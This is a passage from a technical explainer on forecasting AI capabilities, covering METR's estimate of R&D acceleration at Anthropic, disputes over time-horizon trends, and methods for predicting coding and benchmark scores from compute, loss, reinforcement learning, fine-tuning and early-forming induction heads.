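In November 2026 METR tested whether progress had sped up again, this time within Anthropic. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines and comparing their slopes.

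Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so this speed-up comes on top of the one that Ho and colleagues found in 2024.

The interval excludes 1 (no change), but it covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would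 not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The slope can't show this, because a company that hired more people or bought more computing power could produce the same slope. METR relied partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it contained confidential information that Anthropic said "could accelerate other AI developers".

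### Why measurement is getting harder

Two weeks later METR published a wider assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Measuring them is hard partly because it is expensive. METR needs tasks that take people days or weeks, and it has to pay skilled people to do them to find out how long they actually take.

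Long jobs are also less like METR's self-contained tasks, since most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its note on limitations, METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or entirely alone. Researchers can't tell from the tests, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a person.

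Automatically graded tests also tend to overstate how well models do at real work, because when a program can grade a task, developers can train models on similar tasks. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

The November assessment therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other abilities were still improving exponentially. A model can therefore be very good at tasks that a computer can check while remaining weak at tasks that require judgement.

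### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An S-curve rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

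Their S-curve had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't fair, as they acknowledge. They measured errors in the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons largely determine the fit. METR measured errors in the horizon's logarithm, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one.

Their simple curve soon failed to match new results. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this one placed in June 2025. The leading models released just before and after then, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's original data, so the curve implied that horizons would level off at between three and four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. The revised task set had raised some recent models' horizons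 by up to 55%, far too little to explain the difference.

Ge and colleagues also offer a forecast in which a language model's horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning. When the first levels off, the second can keep the product rising, so the result may look like one long exponential. In their fit, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

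METR explains on its methods page why it rejects S-curves, though it doesn't name Ge and colleagues. It has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks almost identical to an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's November results also count against a plateau in the middle of 2026, though only a few months have passed. But Ge and colleagues are right that a smooth trend may depend on a series of breakthroughs. Epoch AI's best-fitting curve, which has a separate line for reasoning models, is consistent with that.

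### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. For the same models, on tasks they complete 80% of the time, horizons estimated from Epoch index scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

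The gap is even larger for the best models. Extending the trend to 1 September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted.

This seriously challenges the idea that a time horizon is the length of job people can hand to a model. METR had warned against that interpretation in a January note. It reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and that some jobs need success rates of at least 98% before they are worth automating.

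Some of the gap comes from how Naam measures it. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and it is well beyond the point where METR considers its own tests reliable. Ho and colleagues found that the Epoch index predicts METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), but they only checked models with horizons of a few hours or less. Tasks that are impossible as written also make the 80% level much harder to reach. If 15% of a model's tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but a busy researcher at OpenAI has no reason to do the same. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that the essay answers.

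In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Completion rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If success rates at OpenAI declined with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's did in METR's tests, the rise from 23% to 46% would mean that the 50% horizon had grown nearly sixfold in seven months. On METR's trend since 2023, it would have grown about threefold. The estimate is rough, because the actual rate of decline is unknown and researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned as they learned what the agents could do. Still, it suggests that models can improve quickly at tasks they complete about half the time while remaining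 too unreliable to do them unsupervised.

Agents have also improved quickly at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These projects are much closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks, but all-or-nothing scoring may make the improvement in quality look steeper than it was.

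## Predicting benchmark scores from compute, data and model family

Developers planning a large training run can forecast its loss fairly well, but they would rather know how many programming problems the finished model will solve. The usual method is to predict the loss from compute and then convert it into a score. Other methods do not use the loss, or use scores on easy tests to predict scores on harder ones.

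### From compute to loss to score

Developers first train a series of small models, fit a scaling law to their losses and extend it to the compute of the planned model. They then plot the small models' scores on a task against their losses and fit a curve, typically an S-curve such as

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. The forecast is the curve's value at the predicted loss.

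Meta forecast benchmark scores for its Llama 3 models this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. It used the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions instead of the loss on general text, where averaging can hide a narrow skill.

A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose b = 0, a = 1, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.90 and the model reaches only 1.95, the forecast is 73% and the real score is 62%. The same error on the flat part of the curve, between losses of 2.50 and 2.55, would change the score by less than half a percentage point.

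Scaling laws fitted to very small models are especially likely to mispredict loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites research that traced disagreements between the Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws to the use of small models. It also cites a survey that found such estimates hard to reproduce.

The curve used to predict score from loss can be wrong even when the loss is exactly right. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports a test in which researchers gave an S-curve each model's true future loss, so any error had to come from the curve. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. The error was about four times as large for models from families not used to fit the curve as for repeat runs of familiar models.

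### Codex's curves

Both relationships were smooth for Codex. Chen and colleagues found that its loss on unseen Python files followed

L(N) = (N / (5.92 × 10⁷))^−0.13

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. Doubling the parameters lowers this loss by about 9%, compared with 5% in Kaplan's formula for general text. The Codex formula gives a loss of about 0.81 for a model with 300 million parameters and 0.50 for one with 12 billion. Codex solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems in one attempt at the smaller size and 28.8% at the larger.

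Pass rates for one attempt and for 100 attempts both followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. To get these curves, Chen and colleagues had to adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. A low temperature worked best for a single attempt, while a high one worked best for 100 because it produced more varied programs and only one of them had to be right.

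These curves suggested that someone could predict how well a larger model would program by training several small models on the same code. Chen and colleagues did not make such a forecast themselves, since they drew the curves after training all the models.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of GPT-4's final loss on company code kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the loss shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the prediction.

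OpenAI also predicted pass rates on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It skipped the loss and fitted pass rates directly to compute:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

Here α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, the ordinary average is 26%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10%.

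OpenAI did not publish its values for α and k, so this example uses invented ones. If a small model's pass rate, averaged this way, is 5%, the left side of the formula is 3.0. If k is 0.15, using 1,000 times the compute lowers that to about 1.06, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 35%.

OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

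This forecast was impressive and covered the skill that had surprised OpenAI in 2020, but the conditions were favourable. OpenAI trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4 and already had a good test of the skill. It left out the hardest problems because the formula only works for pass rates above zero, and it could not measure very low rates reliably. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, but the report gives no advance prediction of that overall figure. OpenAI also did not disclose the model's size, data or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

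OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On a few tasks, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. In one of these, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth making when a good bet lost or a bad one won. GPT-4 reversed the downward trend, so extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Larger models could also do worse on individual HumanEval problems, although the average over many problems changed smoothly as models grew.

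### Inferring skills from public models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead gathered scores for 77 existing models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including HumanEval. A family here is a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

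Models from different families don't follow a single curve of score against compute, because some developers get much higher scores from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few underlying skills that could account for all eight benchmark scores. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

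Three combinations of benchmark scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first accounted for nearly 80% and roughly measured general ability. The second gave most weight to maths and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. A model's HumanEval score therefore mostly reflects its general ability, but part of it is specific to code.

Ruan and colleagues then used two equations. Within each family, a model's skills S rise with the logarithm of its compute C:

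S = θ ln C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. The score on a new task depends only on the skills, through an S-curve that all families share:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

The term β·S is a weighted sum of the three skills, with weights that differ by task. Suppose two model families both gain one point of programming skill for every tenfold increase in compute, but one of them, trained mostly on code, is always a point ahead at the same compute. That family needs only a tenth of the compute to reach the same programming skill, and a single curve can still relate skill to score for both families.

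To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included some that Wei's team had listed as emergent. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps turned into steep but smooth curves. Predictions based on skills were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

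The researchers could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that takes many actions in a row to complete a task) by fitting the curve to weaker models. HumanEval had a large weight in the prediction, so programming skill was a good predictor of success as an agent. But they tested the prediction on only one or two held-out models per agent benchmark, and they estimated GPT-4's skills from its own scores on ordinary benchmarks.

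The method therefore works best when a model exists and somebody has run the easy tests but not the expensive ones. For a model that nobody has trained yet, forecasters must first estimate its skills from smaller members of its family, which the first model in a new family doesn't have.

### How often the fits fail

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggested that forecasters might fit a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but did not show that this would work.

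This problem matters less for code. A model's pass rate is roughly the total probability it assigns to programs that pass the tests. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a programming task has no fixed list of wrong answers that can outrank a correct one. HumanEval scores may therefore be easier to forecast than multiple-choice scores, even though each program either passes or fails.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often loss predicts benchmark score. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed a straight-line relationship between the score and a transformed version of the loss. As loss fell, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

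Comparisons between training data sets could depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web data set seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the second group seemed to improve faster.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found clearly different trends in the two groups' results on three of them. On a test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one group's models but rose and fell in the other's. The groups had used some of the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answers offered. In another case, the trend was missing from one group's results because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

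The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a task will be predictable, but it doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts will fail. Lourie and colleagues tested for a straight line, so they counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure even though a suitable curve might fit it. Their data also came from only two projects. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several sizes or many models that already do better than chance, and a developer trying a new design may have neither.

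### Better fits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Apple replied to the doubts about reliability with 130 training runs of their own. They used models with up to 17 billion parameters and a mixture that was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% maths. They predicted scores directly from compute with a formula much like OpenAI's:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

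The average error on HumanEval was 1.7 percentage points. It was 1.5 points on LBPP, a harder set of Python problems, but scores there were so low that this was an error of about 13% of the score. The largest error was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. When the team compared methods, going through the loss was clearly worse:

| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compute to score, simple formula | 1.5 |
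| Compute to score, formula that allows a bend | 2.0 |
| Compute to loss to score, straight line | 4.4 |
| Compute to loss to score, S-curve | 4.7 |

The team attributes the difference to errors that build up over the two steps. It also extended the formula to include k, the number of attempts at each programming problem. This version's predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points for larger models and more attempts than the team had used to fit it.

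These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Apple's team kept the training method and the data mixture fixed, left out scores within five points of guessing, and used a formula that can produce an S-curve. These choices are reasonable for a developer forecasting its own next model, but they remove many of the conditions under which the other fits failed. Extrapolating over a factor of 6.7 in compute is also much easier than extrapolating over OpenAI's factor of 1,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer extrapolations by using smaller Pythia models to predict the pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter model. On its benchmark, forecasts were useful only when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

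In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Lourie, Hu, Cho and their colleagues tried to address their own criticism by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the score histories of 144 training runs. The network uses data from the first 20% of a new run to predict scores for the rest. This data includes the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, instead of only the average loss. The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curve, and it correctly predicted which of two set-ups would end up with the better score 76.6% of the time.

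Versions of the network that were given only the average loss did worse, which supports the view that averaging loses useful information. But the network predicts how a run will continue after it has started, and programming isn't among the tasks the researchers name.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best score a developer could reasonably hope for with a given amount of compute. They collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them fine-tuned or otherwise trained further, and fitted a curve that 98% of the models' scores should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's compute, the curve was at 54% for a set of hard maths problems.

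They then checked whether curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On maths, new models kept beating the old limit, presumably because developers had found better ways to train for it. None of the six benchmarks tests programming, but computers can check answers in code as they can in maths, so a limit for coding might become outdated just as quickly. The check also covered only amounts of compute used for both old and new models, so it provides little evidence about much larger amounts.

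### When the gains come from reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for loss all concern pre-training, but much of the recent progress in coding comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1. Two models with the same pre-training can therefore differ greatly in ability.

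Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate R during reinforcement learning followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and C is the compute spent on this stage. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half the possible gain after 10,000 processor-hours, with B = 2. It reaches 40% at that point, 52% after 20,000 processor-hours and about 58% after 40,000.

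The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on maths problems, then continued the run to 100,000, and the pass rate stayed close to the curve. A shorter run that mixed maths and code gave predictable curves for both. Three repeats of the same training gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02, so a smaller difference between two methods could easily be chance.

Unlike the formulas for pre-training, this one has a ceiling that depends heavily on the training method. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods also did better early in training but worse later, so a developer who stopped the comparison too soon would have picked the wrong method.

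Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on new problems from the collection they trained on. They saw that this could mislead, because when they trained on small batches of problems, the pass rate kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, therefore checked forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a Qwen model on maths and another on maths with some coding problems, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning.

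The effect of training also depended on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

It is unclear how much reinforcement learning gives models new skills. In maths, trained models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, perhaps because they had become more reliable at some methods and stopped using others. On a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, however, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

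One programming problem was to find the positions where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 programs from the original model compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 from the trained model used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the original model occasionally uses the faster search too.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pre-training loss did better after reinforcement learning, and that the loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning better than scores before it. However, only models with 20 million parameters gave the researchers enough data to estimate a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds power laws for the best model size and training settings for a given amount of compute. These can help a developer plan a run, but they don't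 predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

### What explains a coding score

None of these studies divides coding scores into exact shares due to compute, data and model family, but their relative importance is fairly clear.

The data mix matters most, because compute and model family can raise a score only if the training data covers the skill being tested. Apple's team also trained models on C4, web text from which Google had removed most code, using 44 different amounts of compute. The models' scores on general questions rose predictably, but their scores on code stayed at chance. Even when the data includes some code, a model trained on more of it can match a much larger one. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J did only about as well as a Codex model a twentieth of its size, and GPT-Neo matched one a thirtieth of its size.

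Compute explains most of the differences in ability between models that share the same data and training method, but it is a much poorer guide across model families. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in general ability. Apple's small errors in predicting HumanEval scores are consistent with that finding.

Model family is useful mainly because it stands in for everything a developer did differently, including the choice of data. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a detailed model of underlying skills predicted scores slightly less well than a simple formula with compute and one constant per family. That constant helps with forecasting, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the data, the architecture or the later training made the difference.

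## Predicting skills that smaller models do not yet show

The forecasting methods described so far need models that can already do the task a little. Apple's team left out scores within five points of guessing, and OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. If every available model scores at chance, the curve is flat, and researchers can't use it to tell whether the skill will appear in the next model, in one a thousand times larger, or never.

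Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, call this problem emergence prediction. Researchers have tried to solve it by looking for progress that ordinary tests miss. They have given small models a huge number of attempts at a task, trained them briefly on it, and looked inside them for parts that form before the skill appears.

### Up to 100,000 attempts per problem

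A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts will score zero on almost any ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such low rates with a method they call PassUntil. The model keeps attempting a problem, and a program checks each answer, until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a set number of attempts, such as 100,000.

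Stopping so early makes the estimates too high on average, because a lucky first success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 1% and r is 1, the average estimate is about 4.7%. Hu and colleagues measured small and large models in the same way, so their forecasts are more trustworthy than the estimated rates.

They expected success rates to follow

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for each task. The formula comes from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as a power of model size, the probability of the whole answer rises as the formula describes. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 has the same form, with compute in place of model size.

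To test it, the team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the largest:

| Test | Training text | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
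| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

For these forecasts, the team fitted a separate curve to each problem, because a small model may already solve the easy ones while still failing the hard ones. A single curve for the average across problems overshot the two HumanEval results by 9% and 21%. The small models solved some problems too rarely for the team to fit a curve. For those, the team forecast the loss on a reference solution and converted that loss to a success rate, using the relationship between the two on easier problems.

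The 0.05% error must be partly luck, given the other three errors. The largest model also had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the next largest, and a 6% success rate on HumanEval would show up on an ordinary test. The film and date questions are closer to the hard case, since a model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts could easily score zero on such a test.

On five of eight tasks in which models had to follow strange patterns in a prompt, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues show that needing several correct steps can't explain the acceleration, because under their assumptions the hardest step eventually slows progress. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one becomes dominant as models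 grow. This explanation fitted the curves well, but they didn't look for the mechanisms. If they are right, a forecast based on small models could miss a mechanism that only becomes important in larger ones.

The method also needs tasks on which guessing almost never works. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses hide any tiny improvement.

### Reading a solution instead of writing one

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and a model can have partial ability at a task without ever producing a correct answer. Given someone else's solution, it may assign a high probability to each step even though it could not have written the whole solution.

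*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested this on maths problems with the Pythia models. The formula that linked pass rates to the probability a model assigns to a reference solution stayed stable even when fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. The formulas based on compute were stable only when fitted to models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute. But the forecasts were about equally accurate overall, and a developer using the first formula would still have to predict what probability the future model will assign to the reference solution.

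*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* goes beyond the average probability and calculates 80 statistics as a model processes a solution, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five predictions. The researchers combined these statistics to rank 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters on tests they had not used to choose the combination. On USACO, a set of competition programming problems, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the models' real scores, compared with 0.25 for a ranking based on loss on web text.

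That experiment ranked finished models. The researchers also forecast how one 7-billion-parameter model would perform later in its training. They used its first 80,000 steps to predict its scores at step 1.4 million, with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, less than half the error of methods based on loss or compute. All ten tests were multiple-choice, and none involved programming.

### Fine-tuning the small models first

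Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models, those with a higher pre-training loss. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results to estimate the pre-training loss at which a model should be able to do the task with only a few examples in its prompt.

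They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is its score before the skill appears, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fit. Suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.1 with 500 and at 2.0 with 50. Extending this pattern to the five examples in a few-shot prompt gives a loss of 1.9. Researchers can then use a scaling law to estimate how large a model must be to reach that loss.

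The team tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models. Checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on four tests, while the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned all four by the end of training. Using only the smaller model's checkpoints, Snell and colleagues predicted the loss at which each skill would appear to within 0.1. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction:

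| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

Even these modest leads depend on how much error one accepts. Under Kaplan's scaling law, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about twice as many parameters, so a forecast could be off by about a factor of two in parameter count and still count as a success. The GSM8K result is also less secure than it looks, because one forecast made between two successful ones narrowly failed.

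In a harder test, Snell and colleagues used the APPS programming problems and Meta's Llama 2 models. With one attempt per problem, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. The researchers fine-tuned all three on different amounts of APPS data and forecast that the skill would begin to appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large. The forecast also covers only the size at which scores would start to rise, not how good the model would be.

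Nobody fully understands why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

### Watching for a part that forms early

An induction head lets a model continue a repeated sequence. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the formation of this previous-token head could be used to predict that the copying skill was about to appear.

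Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. They formed an attention head that appeared before copying in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before the network learned to copy, a warning equal to about 15% of the training up to then.

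A rule based on training loss, tuned in hindsight to perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the skill as it arrived. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) instead estimates the timing from training settings such as batch size and context length. But all 30 networks had the same settings, so that method would give the same estimate for each of them.

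Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. The rule predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten networks with a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

Howe also checked for false alarms, using 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The alarm did not go off for any of them.

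Howe next designed a language to trigger false alarms. In it, knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so the earlier head is useful by itself. Howe trained ten networks on this language while preventing them from learning to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten. Howe then changed the alarm to also require a slight improvement in copying at the same time as the head. The combined alarm had no false alarms in these ten networks and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in networks that did learn to copy. Howe reports no false alarms from the combined alarm in 33 networks altogether that were prevented from learning to copy. This is encouraging, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also give no false alarms in 33 networks more than a third of the time.

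The fixed waiting time no longer predicted when the skill would appear once Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, made the gap between the head appearing and the skill appearing 2.3 times as long. A ratio worked better, with the skill typically appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. In a new test with another learning rate, the ratios for all five networks fell within the predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36.

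Howe acknowledges that the forecasts cover one skill in very small networks, and that researchers already knew which part forms first. They don't know this for most skills that worry people. A laboratory training its largest model also has only one run, so it can't check for false alarms using matching runs in which it has blocked the skill.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, applied a similar idea to larger public models. Dong measured when the earlier head and the induction head formed in five Pythia models and found that the ratio between the two times was typically 1.241. Dong used this ratio to predict when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models, including one with a billion parameters. The median error was 5%. OLMo-1B, which another developer trained on different data, had a ratio of 1.244.

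The Pythia forecasts were easier to make than they sound. Howe found that five Pythia models all learned to copy after about 2.1 billion tokens, so guessing the same number for the next one would work fairly well. The agreement with OLMo-1B is better evidence that the ratio is general.

Dong also tracked a more practical skill, learning from a few examples in the prompt how to label new ones. In the larger models, this skill appeared about five times as late in training as induction heads. The model with 70 million parameters never learned it, so a forecast based only on induction heads would have wrongly predicted the skill in that model.

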